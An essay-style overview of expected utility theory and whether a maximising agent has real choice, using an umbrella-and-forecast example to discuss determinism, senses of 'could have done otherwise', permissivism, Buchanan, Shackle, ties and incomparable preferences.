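# Expected utility maximisation and whether an agent has any real choice among actions

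## What an expected utility maximiser is, and what "real choice" could mean

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that scores each available action, using its beliefs about the world and a measure of how much it wants each possible result, then takes the action with the highest score. Economists and philosophers use this agent as their standard model of rational choice. The model belongs to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

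An expected utility maximiser compares several actions, but its beliefs and desires make only one of them best, ties aside. If the agent never departs from the rule, it will take that action every time, and it is hard to say in what sense it could have taken any of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard view is that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent does, though that view has critics.

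Decision theorists who have noticed the puzzle disagree about it. In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, List (2024) quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who called free will an illusion that rational decision making cannot do without. List instead thinks that decision theorists already commit themselves to several possible actions when they separate what an agent can do from what it would be rational for it to do. The dispute is partly about how the world works and partly about the word "could", so it helps to describe the parts of the model first.

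### The rule

The options are the actions that the decision problem counts as available to the agent, and the full set of them is the menu. The states are ways the world might be that the agent does not control but that affect how things turn out. An option together with a state gives an outcome.

The agent has two attitudes towards all this. It has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and its credences across all the states add up to 1. It also has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Write P(s) for the agent's credence in state s, and U(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that follows if it takes option a in state s. The expected utility of a is then

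EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. In words: take each state in turn, multiply how good the result would be by how likely the agent thinks the state is, and add up the products. This gives an average of the possible utilities, with likelier states counting for more. The agent does this for every option on the menu and takes the option with the highest value.

The formula uses the same credence P(s) for every option. This is harmless if taking an option gives no evidence about which state obtains, but decision theorists disagree about whether to do it otherwise. Causal decision theorists evaluate an action by what it would bring about, and the formula is one way to write their view if the agent can't influence the states. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an action by how good it would be to learn that the agent takes it, so they replace P(s) with the agent's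 credence in s given that it takes a.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the usual set-up assumes that no state rules out any act. Whoever draws up the decision problem has therefore put several possible actions into it before anyone calculates anything. States must also be fairly coarse, such as "it rains". If earlier events fix the agent's behaviour, a state that described the agent's brain down to the last particle would violate the assumption by ruling out every act but one.

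### The umbrella

The encyclopedia's own illustration is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the walker's utilities are these:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Carrying the umbrella is a mild nuisance whatever the weather, so taking it always has a utility of 7. Leaving it has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so the agent takes it. If the forecast improves and the credence drops to 0.2, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 8, and the agent leaves it. At a credence of 0.3, the two options tie at 7.

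The 7 is a utility, which contemporary decision theorists mostly treat as a measure of preference, not of money or pleasure. The preferences need not be selfish. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published the classic version of the theory in 1944, measured utility with lotteries. In this example, the worst outcome (wet) gets a 0 and the best (dry, hands free) gets a 10. If the agent likes being dry with an umbrella exactly as much as a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst, being dry with an umbrella gets 0.7 × 10 = 7. Leaving the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 0.3 is that same lottery, which is why the tie falls at 0.3.

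The end points 0 and 10 are arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding 1 would not change any decision. But the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities do matter. If the 7 were lowered to 5, the agent would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but at a 0.4 chance of rain it would leave the umbrella at home, by 6 to 5. So changing either the agent's credences or its utilities can change what it does. If those and the available actions are all fixed, nothing else in the model can change the 7-to-6 result.

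The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, discusses several arguments for maximising expected utility. One is that an agent who faces the same gamble over and over will almost certainly do best in total by following this rule. Another starts from a few conditions on preferences, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent whose preferences meet the conditions will choose between lotteries as the rule requires, and agents who violate them can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they began. Schwarz is not wholly convinced, and he gives cases where sensible people seem to break the rule, such as a mother who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat than hand it to either one. Real people often break the rule, and the puzzle about choice is sharpest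 for an idealised agent that never does.

### Determinism, and agents with work to do

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) defines it formally in terms of histories, which are complete courses of events. Determinism holds if any two histories that the laws allow, and that match up to some moment, also match at every later moment. Under indeterminism, at least two histories that the laws allow match up to some moment and then differ.

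Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies it. Philosophers usually use "free will" to mean whatever control over their actions people need to deserve praise or blame for them, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Incompatibilists worry that determinism leaves an agent no alternatives. They also worry that it rules out sourcehood, which means being the real origin of an action and not just a place through which earlier causes pass. An agent could have alternatives and still not be the source of what it does, so answering the first worry doesn't automatically answer the second.

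Physical determinism is also different from the umbrella agent's credences and utilities fixing its action, and neither guarantees the other. A reliable reasoner made of slightly random parts could still take the umbrella at a credence of 0.4 practically every time. List points out that many different arrangements of particles can underlie the same state of mind. Two agents might therefore share every belief and preference but differ in some microscopic detail and act differently, each by deterministic physics. For the umbrella agent, this could most obviously happen at a credence of 0.3, where its options tie in expected utility and some lower-level detail has to determine what it does.

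A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing power, as every real agent does. Such agents face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what they already know, because they have not worked it out. For example, anyone who knows arithmetic has all the information needed to tell whether 8,633 is prime, but most people would have to try some divisions to find that it is 89 times 97. The umbrella agent is briefly in this position when it has its credences and utilities but has not yet multiplied them.

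### Four senses of "it could have done otherwise"

When the chance of rain is 0.4, the agent takes its umbrella. The question "Could it have left the umbrella at home?" has at least four readings, and the answer may differ between them.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can" helps explain why. As List reports her view, "can" always includes an implicit "in view of": someone can do something in view of certain facts if doing it is consistent with those facts. A traveller might be able to fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but not in view of her bank balance.

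That account needs some care, since Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects to a very similar one from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone who has never learnt Finnish can't speak it for that reason, but it is logically possible to speak a language one never learnt. The natural repair is to include general truths about how people acquire languages among the facts held fixed. Similarly, under determinism, the past excludes actions only in combination with the laws of nature.

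In the **physical sense**, the agent had a real choice if the whole past and the laws of nature allowed it to leave the umbrella behind. If determinism is true, they did not, and they have never allowed any agent to act other than it did. If determinism is false, they may have, but the alternative could have depended on a random misfire in the agent's brain. As List says, getting from randomness to free will would take a further argument.

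In the **psychological sense**, only facts about the agent's mind and surroundings stay fixed, and the microscopic detail can vary. List thinks people normally use this sense when they say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar. They are talking about what his capacities as an agent allowed, not what the full physical history of the world up to that day allowed.

Whether the agent could have acted otherwise depends on how much of its mind we hold fixed. If we hold fixed only the umbrella agent's ability to leave things at home, it could have left the umbrella. If we also hold fixed its exact credences, its exact utilities and the fact that it always maximises expected utility, it could not. The case is less clear for humans, who sometimes act against their own preferences. List takes this as a sign that beliefs and preferences don't fully determine what a person does. He accepts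 that free will in his sense would be threatened if psychology turned out to be deterministic. An ideal maximiser's psychology seems close to deterministic.

In the **conditional sense**, an agent could have done otherwise if it would have done otherwise had it preferred to. The umbrella agent meets this condition, because it would have left the umbrella at home if carrying it had been worth 5 to it instead of 7. If someone had chained the umbrella to its wrist, it would not have met the condition, since no difference in its preferences would have changed what it did. Earlier compatibilists liked this reading because it separates what depends on the agent's will from what doesn't, and because the condition can hold in a deterministic world.

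The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes a case in which an agent has a choice in the conditional sense but not the psychological one. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond puppy and a black one and tells her to pick whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted the blond puppy, she would have picked it up, so she passes the conditional test. But she could never have wanted it, and most people would say that it was not really available to her.

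How informative the conditional sense is also depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in what an agent chooses or would choose. On that view, "it would have chosen otherwise had it preferred to" comes close to "it would have chosen otherwise had it been disposed to choose otherwise", which is true but tells us almost nothing. The conditional sense is more informative if preferences are judgements that explain choices, as most philosophers and decision theorists think.

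In the **epistemic sense**, an action was open if, for all the agent knew while deciding, it might take that action. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) describes Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. One explanation of why both seem open to her is that she does not yet know what she will decide. Fernandes thinks this explanation is more promising than the rivals she considers, though she does not fully defend it. It explains why an agent appears free, whether or not the agent is free in some further way.

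Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) ties this to how a decision procedure works. To choose by consequences, a program has to trace what would follow if it output A, then what would follow if it output B, and only then rank the results. It can't skip these steps and "just output the one it was always going to output", because nothing inside the program has identified that output until the ranking is done. For the umbrella agent, the options stay open in this sense until it finishes the multiplication. A bystander who knows the same numbers and is quicker at arithmetic could work out the agent's action sooner.

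Yudkowsky also warns against confusing the epistemic and conditional senses. For all they know, someone may have a heart attack at any time, but they can't have one whenever they want. A contented hiker could step off a cliff if she wanted to, but she knows she won't.

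## How evidence and a fixed utility function settle the action

So far the umbrella agent has had a credence in rain with no stated source. Agents usually get their credences from evidence, and adding that evidence to the model makes the agent look even more like a machine that takes in a forecast and produces an action.

### From forecast to action

Suppose it rains on one day in five where the agent lives, so its prior, the credence it has in rain before hearing any forecast, is 0.2. The agent knows that the local forecaster predicts rain with probability 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't.

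An ideal maximiser revises its credences by Bayes's rule, which is easiest to follow by counting days. Out of 100 typical days, 20 are wet, and the forecaster predicts rain on 16 of them. The other 80 are dry, and she wrongly predicts rain on 16 of those too. So she predicts rain 32 times and is right half the time. In symbols,

P(rain | rain forecast) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

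On the remaining 68 days she predicts dry weather, and it rains on 4 of them. The agent's credence in rain after a dry forecast is therefore 4/68, or about 0.06. The utilities are still 7 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, 10 for going without it on a dry day and 0 for getting wet. Together, the credence and the utilities determine which action has the higher expected utility.

| Forecast | Credence in rain | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it | Action |
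|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | Take it |
| Dry | about 0.06 | 7 | about 9.4 | Leave it |

A policy is a rule that says which action to take for each body of evidence. With two forecasts and two options, there are four possible policies. If the agent had to commit to one before hearing the forecast, following the forecast would have an expected utility of 8.64. Always leaving the umbrella would have 8, always taking it 7, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests 6.36. So in this example an agent that plans ahead takes the same actions as one that waits for the forecast and then calculates. Either way, the agent is a mathematical function that assigns exactly one action to each body of evidence.

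The forecast settles the action only when the agent's prior, updating rule, utilities and available actions are all fixed. Changing any one of them can change what the agent does when the forecaster predicts rain. With a prior of 0.05, the same forecast would raise its credence in rain only to about 0.17, and it would leave the umbrella at home. It would also leave the umbrella if its updating rule ignored forecasts and kept the credence at 0.2. If carrying the umbrella had a utility of only 4, leaving it would have the higher expected utility, at 5. And if a hooded jacket with a utility of 8 in any weather were also available, the agent would wear that instead.

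If an agent maximises expected utility, its prior, evidence, updating rule, utilities and available actions together determine what it does, unless two or more actions tie for best. The economist Brian Loasby gives a similar list in *Evolution and Institutions*, where he says that theories of rational choice appear to need a complete definition of the problem for everyone, perhaps with probabilities for a specific set of outcomes and Bayesian rules for revising them.

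None of this assumes physical determinism. That the agent takes the umbrella follows from the description of the agent, whatever it is made of.

### Whether the evidence could do it alone

Of the things that determine the action, the prior seems the least constrained. Two sensible people might start with different credences, hear the same forecast and still end up with different credences. Philosophers disagree about whether both could be fully rational.

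Roger White defends the uniqueness thesis. Bradley, in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, states it for credences as the claim that, given any hypothesis and any total body of evidence, only one credence in the hypothesis is rational. Permissivists think more than one can be. If White is right, the list no longer needs to include the prior for a fully rational agent. The credence of 0.2 would be the only rational response to the weather records, and any fully rational agent with the same records and forecast would have to end up at 0.5.

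White's main worry about permissivism is that it makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits both believing that it will rain and believing that it won't, someone who weighs it carefully seems no better placed than someone who swallows a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. White's argument is against extreme permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make it rational to believe a claim and also rational to believe its negation. *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments in detail and concludes that they fail. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* offers another argument against the extreme view, using the weaker assumption that likelihoods are objective. In the umbrella example, the likelihoods are the forecaster's 0.8 and 0.2, and the assumption puts no substantive limits on the agent's prior.

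A permissivist about the umbrella can avoid the extreme view and claim only that the evidence permits credences in rain of both 0.25 and 0.5, since the agent leaves the umbrella at 0.25 and takes it at 0.5. Even this modest position has critics. Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, objects that permissivists can't explain why some bodies of evidence are permissive or how permissive they are. Someone who thinks the evidence permits any credence from 0.4 to 0.6 should be able to say what is wrong with 0.61. Ginger Schultheis objects that permissivism allows credences that are worse than some alternative whichever way the uncertainty about what is rational turns out. Bradley thinks permissivists can block this objection, depending on whether people should be certain that their own credences are rational.

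On the other side, *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) defends permissivism and argues that it removes some of the worry people feel on learning that they hold a belief because of where they grew up or went to school. If the evidence permits several responses, a person's upbringing may explain which one she has without making it irrational.

The dispute is unresolved, but it has a limited effect on what the umbrella agent does. Even if White is right, evidence alone does not fix the action, because two agents with the same credence of 0.5 will act differently if carrying an umbrella is worth 7 to one and 4 to the other. Different priors can also lead to the same action. With this forecaster and these utilities, every agent with a prior between about 0.1 and 0.63 follows the forecast.

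If White is wrong, that need not give any particular agent more choice. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, point out that permissivism might concern what a single individual could rationally believe. It might instead mean only that different people may respond differently to the same evidence, which is compatible with each person's prior fixing her response. Only permissivism about a single individual would help the umbrella agent. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) argues that the usual arguments for permissivism between people support this stronger kind too. Even if they do, an agent that could rationally have a credence of either 0.25 or 0.5 still has to end up with one of them. Any reason it has for settling on 0.25 is one more input to the function, and without a reason its credence is as arbitrary as one produced by White's pill.

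### Buchanan's argument

James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986, thought that economists had defined choice out of existence. He set out the argument in "Is Economics the Science of Choice?", an essay of 1969 that appears in *Economic Inquiry and Its Logic* (2000). It goes roughly like this:

1. To choose is to select consciously from among alternatives. To behave is just to act, and the word implies no such selection.
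2. Behaviour can be predetermined, and therefore predictable. But "Choice, by its nature, cannot be predetermined and remain choice."
3. A science has to make predictions that evidence could in principle refute.
4. Economists get predictions of this kind by putting restrictions on people's utility functions, and the more they restrict them, the more they can predict.
5. If they fully specify how someone trades off every good against every other, that person's behaviour becomes completely predictable in the abstract.
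6. So a theory with a fully specified utility function is about behaviour, and "science of choice" is a contradiction in terms.

The fourth step is gradual. The principle that people take whatever they rank highest predicts nothing by itself, because it doesn't include anyone's ranking. If an economist adds that umbrellas are a good, she can predict that people will buy more of them when their price falls relative to other goods. She still can't predict whether a particular shopper will buy an umbrella or a hat, and Buchanan allows that the shopper "chooses" in this limited sense. Once she adds the shopper's trade-offs between umbrellas, hats and money, she can predict that too. At this point, Buchanan says, the actor is "programmed". In his book *Cost and Choice*, published the same year, he calls the economic man of predictive theory an automaton.

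According to the account of Buchanan's view by Essential Scholars (2023), someone who knows for certain that a peach will satisfy her more than a pear acts mechanically when she takes the peach. The account compares this to being able to buy the same glass of beer for $5 or $6, which people would say is "not much of a choice".

That phrase doesn't really support Buchanan's conclusion. People also say it when one option is much better than the other, and they don't usually mean that the drinker was unable to pay $6. If we separate what an agent can do from what it would be rational to do, as List does, the drinker has two options and an easy decision. The philosopher Isaac Levi later argued more carefully for a similar conclusion, starting from an agent's certainty that it will choose rationally.

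A more serious problem is that Buchanan moves between two ideas, that an economist has specified the utility function and that the agent has a fixed one. If an economist learns that carrying the umbrella is worth 7 to the umbrella agent, she can predict its action, but the agent hasn't changed. Its action would have been just as fixed if nobody had ever learnt the number. So the argument has to depend on the function being fixed, and it then rests almost entirely on the claim in its second step that nothing predetermined can be a choice. Compatibilists deny that claim, and Buchanan supports it only by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "choice". In a footnote he grants that choice would be an illusion in a wholly deterministic universe, and he declines to discuss the issue.

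### Uncertainty and invented preferences

Buchanan's remedy was to put uncertainty back into economics. In a November 1963 address, as the economist Alain Marciano recounts for Econlib, he complained that a science of choice either ignores uncertainty or assumes that people know what they want. On those assumptions, a computer could work out what they will do. Similarly, Econlib's *Cost and the Agony of Choice* (2020) argues that people agonise over colleges or medical treatments because their goals conflict and they don't know how things will turn out, whereas a maximiser with all the relevant information "can do no other".

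The umbrella agent's action is fixed even though the agent doesn't know whether it will rain, and is almost as uncertain as possible after a forecast of rain. This is because expected utility theory represents uncertainty about the weather as a credence and calculates with it. To escape Buchanan's argument, an agent would have to be uncertain about something the model holds fixed, such as what it wants or what it could do.

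Buchanan came to emphasise wants. In a short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, he denied that people have finished utility functions before they choose. An economist can later describe someone's decisions as if the person had been maximising some function, but that function came into being as the person chose. People therefore don't know what they will choose until they are choosing. Even an omniscient planner couldn't know it, he argued, unless we rule out free will.

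The economist Mario Rizzo (2013) argues in *James M. Buchanan* that a person grows through experience and works out what she wants as she goes, and that a choice is the last phase of creating a preference. His example is someone writing a living will, who may have no existing preferences about the treatments it covers. Consent matters in such cases partly because the person forms her values by giving it.

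This seems true of many important decisions. But it doesn't show that they are free in a way the umbrella agent's decisions aren't, since the process that creates a preference might itself be determined by the person's earlier state and her experiences. A planner who knew enough could then predict the preference. Buchanan rules this out by assuming free will, which is what was in question. And if nothing earlier settles which preference she forms, it is hard to see why it should count as her creation rather than an accident.

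In the later *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism*, Buchanan and Vanberg (2002) distinguish creative choices, such as an entrepreneur's, from reactive ones, in which people respond to changes that others have made. They think reactive choices are common and, within limits, predictable, but still call them choices. On that usage, the umbrella agent would choose too, if only reactively. This is hard to reconcile with Buchanan's 1969 claim that predetermined choice is a contradiction, unless the limits on prediction alone keep reactive choices from being predetermined.

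### Loasby's paradox and Shackle's new beginnings

Loasby wrote in 1976 that if knowledge is perfect and the logic of choice is "complete and compelling, then choice disappears", leaving only stimulus and response (quoted in Augier 2001, *Typicality and Novelty*). Yet economists study reasoned choice, which requires some knowledge and some logic. In Augier's summary, choice must be neither predetermined nor random.

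The umbrella agent's action is predetermined. If an agent instead tossed a coin whatever the forecast, its action would be random. Mixing the two doesn't obviously help, because an agent that followed its calculation nine times out of ten and did the opposite on the tenth would just be a maximiser with a fault. Loasby's paradox has a solution only if an action can depend on the agent's reasons without being fully settled by them, and without chance settling the rest.

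The British economist George Shackle believed that people have a real choice among actions. He saw a decision as a choice between imagined futures, because it is too late to reject something once it is being experienced. No one can list all these futures in advance. Shackle (1986), in *Decision*, says that the decision maker has to invent the actions he will choose among and their possible consequences, and stops inventing only when he reaches a deadline. His decision is then a new beginning. Latsis (2015), in *Shackle on Time, Uncertainty and Process*, quotes Shackle as saying that a choice can be "in some respects an uncaused cause".

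Shackle paired this with an alternative to expected utility, which Latsis explains with the example of an investor comparing ventures. The investor has no numerical probabilities for the outcomes. For each venture, he picks out the best outcome he can seriously hope for and the worst he can't rule out, and judges how possible each is by how surprised he would be if it happened. A walker who decided this way would think up her own options instead of working from two that somebody else had drawn up. On seeing the clouds, she might think of calling a taxi, or of staying at home and asking her friend to visit.

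Shackle described choice as taking place under "bounded uncertainty", in which a person's beliefs about nature and human abilities limit what she can seriously imagine. Buchanan and Vanberg cite his view that choice would be pointless if the present already contained the whole future, since a choice would then change nothing, or if any state of the world could follow any other, since a choice would then have no reliable effects.

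Shackle is persuasive about where options come from. Decision theorists write down the options before the calculation starts, but a real person has to think of them, which is often much of the work. Still, ideas that nobody could list in advance may have causes. The walker may think of a taxi because she took one last week. Her action would then still be a function of her evidence and memories, though no observer could write that function down. Latsis reports that Shackle derived the unpredictability of choices from the lack of any objective limit on what people imagine. That may be enough for unpredictability, but an uncaused cause is a much stronger claim. It also leaves open what makes an uncaused event something the walker did, the same question that Loasby's paradox raises about randomness. Augier thinks that Shackle left the paradox unfinished because he never explained where people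 get the knowledge that limits their imagination.

### Whether a utility function causes anything

One can also resist Buchanan by denying that a utility function makes anyone do anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, not from utilities. They proved that if the preferences meet certain conditions, utilities can be assigned so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a stronger result, starting from preferences between acts whose results depend on the state of the world and assuming no probabilities. If those preferences meet his conditions, an observer can use them to work out both the agent's credences and a utility function. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

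On this view, the umbrella agent's 7 summarises what it would choose. An observer finds out what the agent would do at each chance of rain, sees that it switches at 0.3, and writes down 7. She would be wrong to then say that it took the umbrella because carrying it had a utility of 7, since she derived the 7 from its choices. Rizzo describes this as the dominant view in standard economics and quotes a textbook by Geoffrey Jehle and Philip Reny that calls the utility function "simply a convenient device for summarizing" preferences. He contrasts it with an older view, from John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, which allows for preferences that exist in the mind before the choice and help to cause it.

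The reply does correct the mistaken view that a utility function is a force that stops the agent from leaving the umbrella behind. If the agent had left the umbrella behind at a credence of 0.5, the observer would have written down 5 or less instead of 7. Since she would have changed the number to fit whatever the agent did, the number can't have prevented the agent from doing anything.

But the reply achieves this by leaving the theory with very little content. Anyone can describe a rock as a maximiser whose strongest preference is to stay where it is. Buchanan and Vanberg similarly complain that economists can rescue the maximising account of creative choice only by defining what people maximise as whatever they choose. The reply also leaves the pattern of choices unexplained. Rizzo asks how an agent's choices could all be consistent, as the theorems require, if the agent had no preferences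 before making them. Presumably something in the agent explains why it takes the umbrella at every credence above 0.3 and at none below. If that something is fixed, so is the action, and the puzzle about choice returns, whatever we call the thing that fixes the action.

The premise that people have a fixed utility function may be false. Rizzo describes experiments on preference reversal that use pairs of bets such as an 8% chance of winning $100 and an 80% chance of winning $10, each worth $8 on average. People put a higher price on the first bet but pick the second when asked to choose between them. The usual explanation is that the form of the question determines the answer. So people may well have no stored utility function to consult. That would give them little freedom, however, if the wording of a question determines what they do instead.

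Suppose instead that the agent does store a utility function. A programmer writes the umbrella agent as a short program whose memory holds the four utilities, the prior and the forecaster's error rates. When a forecast arrives, the program applies Bayes's rule, computes the two expected utilities and outputs the action with the larger one. If someone changes both 7s to 4s, the program will output "leave it" the next time the forecaster predicts rain. The utility function is therefore one of the causes of this agent's action, and it is wrong to call it a mere description.

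The representation theorems still apply to this program. An observer who knew only what it did in each situation could work out its utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. If a fault made the program read each 7 as a 4, the observer would infer 4 while the memory still held 7. "Utility function" therefore refers to two things: a pattern in an agent's choices, and a component that some agents use to make them. The "mere description" reply is only about the pattern, so it does not help with an agent that explicitly computes with the component, which is the hardest case for the puzzle.

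### Determined by its own reasons

A compatibilist can accept that the stored numbers cause the action and deny that this reduces the agent's control. The agent's credences are its beliefs about the weather, and its utilities are what it cares about. If these settle what it does, the agent is in control, and it would have less control if they didn't.

The faulty maximiser that does the opposite of what it calculates one time in ten illustrates this. If the fault is truly random, that agent could do otherwise even in the physical sense. The fault lets it leave its umbrella at home when it thinks it should take it, but lowers its expected utility, before it hears the forecast, from 8.64 to about 8.41. No agent with these utilities would want the change, and it's hard to see the extra possibility as extra freedom.

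That is a good argument against adding noise, but an incompatibilist can agree with all of it. A random agent's lack of control doesn't show that a determined agent has control, and perhaps neither has it. What a thermostat does is also a function of what it detects, and few people would say that it chooses to turn on the heating.

The compatibilist can point out that the umbrella agent chooses its action by representing what would happen if it left the umbrella behind. If the forecaster became less reliable, or a hooded jacket appeared in the hall, the agent would adjust without being redesigned, which an ordinary thermostat can't do. The difference may be one of degree, but people care about this sort of difference when they ask whether someone acted on reasons or merely reacted, a distinction that Loasby's "stimulus and response" leaves out.

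This makes a fairly strong case that the agent controls whether it takes the umbrella, but it does less to address the worry about sourcehood. Suppose two agents have identical credences and utilities, but one came to dislike getting wet over years of cold walks, while a programmer set the other's utilities. They take their umbrellas on the same mornings, after the same calculations. Some compatibilists think that an agent's history matters to whether its reasons are its own, and others think that only its present workings matter. Expected utility theory doesn't show which view is right, because it takes the utilities as given and contains no step at which either agent could have chosen them.

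## Ties, incomparable options and the choice of ends

A fixed utility function may leave some choices open. Two options can tie for best, an agent may have no view on how two options compare, and some agents might be able to change what they want.

### Exact ties

If the umbrella agent's prior credence in rain were 3/31, a forecast of rain would raise it to exactly 0.3, where the two options tie. The rule "take the best option" would then not determine which to take.

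Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed such cases in a 1977 paper, "Picking and Choosing". By their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives. They pick when they are indifferent, as most shoppers are between two identical cans of soup. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* adds that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons. A sailor on a sinking ship who grabs one of two identical life jackets is picking, even though it matters enormously that she takes one.

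So a maximiser seems to have some latitude, but only where it doesn't matter which option it takes. Descartes called indifference "the lowest grade of freedom", since someone who always saw clearly what was good would never be indifferent. The medieval philosopher al-Ghazali gave ties more weight. He imagined a man facing two equally appetising dates, and concluded that anyone who can take one must have a power to differentiate between similar things. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, quotes both and sides more with al-Ghazali. He objects to philosophers who defend determinism by supposing that some unnoticed influence, such as sunlight on one of the options, always decides the choice. He doubts that this is more plausible than accepting that we have a power to pick.

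In the umbrella program, the programmer's wording settles ties, though she may never have thought about them. If she wrote "take the umbrella if its expected utility is at least as high", the program takes it when there is a tie. If she wrote "higher" instead of "at least as high", the program leaves it. People's habits, such as reaching for the nearer can, may settle ties in a similar way. So ties show that the utilities don't settle every action, but not that the agent settles the rest.

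### Tossing a coin

An agent could also hand the decision to a coin. If it takes option a with probability q and otherwise takes b, the expected utility of this mixture is

EU(mixture) = q × EU(a) + (1 − q) × EU(b)

The expected utility of randomising between two options is a weighted average of their expected utilities, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.5, taking the umbrella is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 5. Tossing a fair coin to decide is worth 6. Using a biased coin that gives a 90% chance of taking the umbrella is worth 6.8, still less than taking it for certain. The same holds for mixtures of any number of options. Randomising does as well as the best single option only if every option that might result is itself tied for best.

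The argument assumes that nothing responds to the randomising. A footballer taking penalties may do better by varying her shots at random, because a goalkeeper who can predict her will dive the right way. Randomising can also help an agent whose memory is too poor to tell two situations apart.

The mother who would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child can still be maximising expected utility. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the first thing to check in such cases is whether the description of the outcomes includes everything the agent cares about. Suppose she assigns a utility of 5 to Ben getting the treat and 4 to Abbie getting it, and adds 2 to either if a fair procedure decided. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5, while giving the treat straight to Ben has a utility of 5. The toss is a separate option with better outcomes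 than the others, so a maximiser with her utilities would have to choose it.

### Preferences with gaps

Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that for a maximiser no choice is difficult in principle. The calculation may be hard, but it leaves either one option best or several tied. Choosing between two careers doesn't usually feel like such a calculation, and one explanation is that people's preferences have gaps.

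The completeness axiom requires that for any two options A and B, the agent finds A at least as preferable as B, or B at least as preferable as A. If both are true, the agent is indifferent. If neither is true, the agent's preferences have a gap, which the axiom rules out. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so no single utility function can represent preferences with gaps. Strictly speaking, then, an agent with such preferences is not an expected utility maximiser.

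Many philosophers think an agent could be rational even if its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it cannot compare some options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. For economists who equate preferences with choices, preferences are automatically complete, because anyone who has to choose will take one of the options.

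A small improvement to one of two options can show whether they are tied or unranked. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, considers someone deciding between careers in philosophy and law who thinks that neither is better. If the two were tied, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice. But she may prefer the better-paid law career to the original one and still not prefer it to philosophy, in which case the original careers were not tied.

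Perhaps one career is better and she doesn't know which. Chang replies with an example in which ignorance is less likely. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither tastier. She is normally the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. This is a good argument that ignorance doesn't always explain why someone can't rank two options. It is less convincing about careers, since people don't know how their careers would go.

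In *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Elson treats gaps as a kind of vagueness. On one version of his view, a person's desires are imprecise and can be made precise in several ways, each of which ranks all the options. In the umbrella example, suppose there is no fact about exactly how much of a nuisance the agent finds its umbrella, so that carrying it is worth anything from 4 to 7. At a credence in rain of 0.5, leaving it is worth 5, so taking it is better on some ways of making the utilities precise and worse on others. A more comfortable handle would add 0.5 on all of them, but the new range of 4.5 to 7.5 would still include values on both sides of 5. So the agent passes the small-improvement test for having a gap.

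Elson thinks either option is acceptable in such a case, since no critic could truthfully say that the agent definitely ought to have taken the other. Chang rejects this account because it would make it rational to settle every hard choice arbitrarily, which she thinks misses what makes such choices hard.

### What the will might add

Gaps look more promising than ties as a place to find room for choice, because a great deal can be at stake. Joseph Raz thinks gaps are the normal case. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, explains that Raz rejects the view that people typically do whatever they think they have most reason to do. On his view, reasons rule out some options and leave several eligible, and the will selects one of these. *Charity or char*, a review of Raz's work in Times Higher Education, gives the example of someone who gets a modest pay rise and could either give more to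 charity or employ a cleaner. Both options are eligible, so she simply has to decide.

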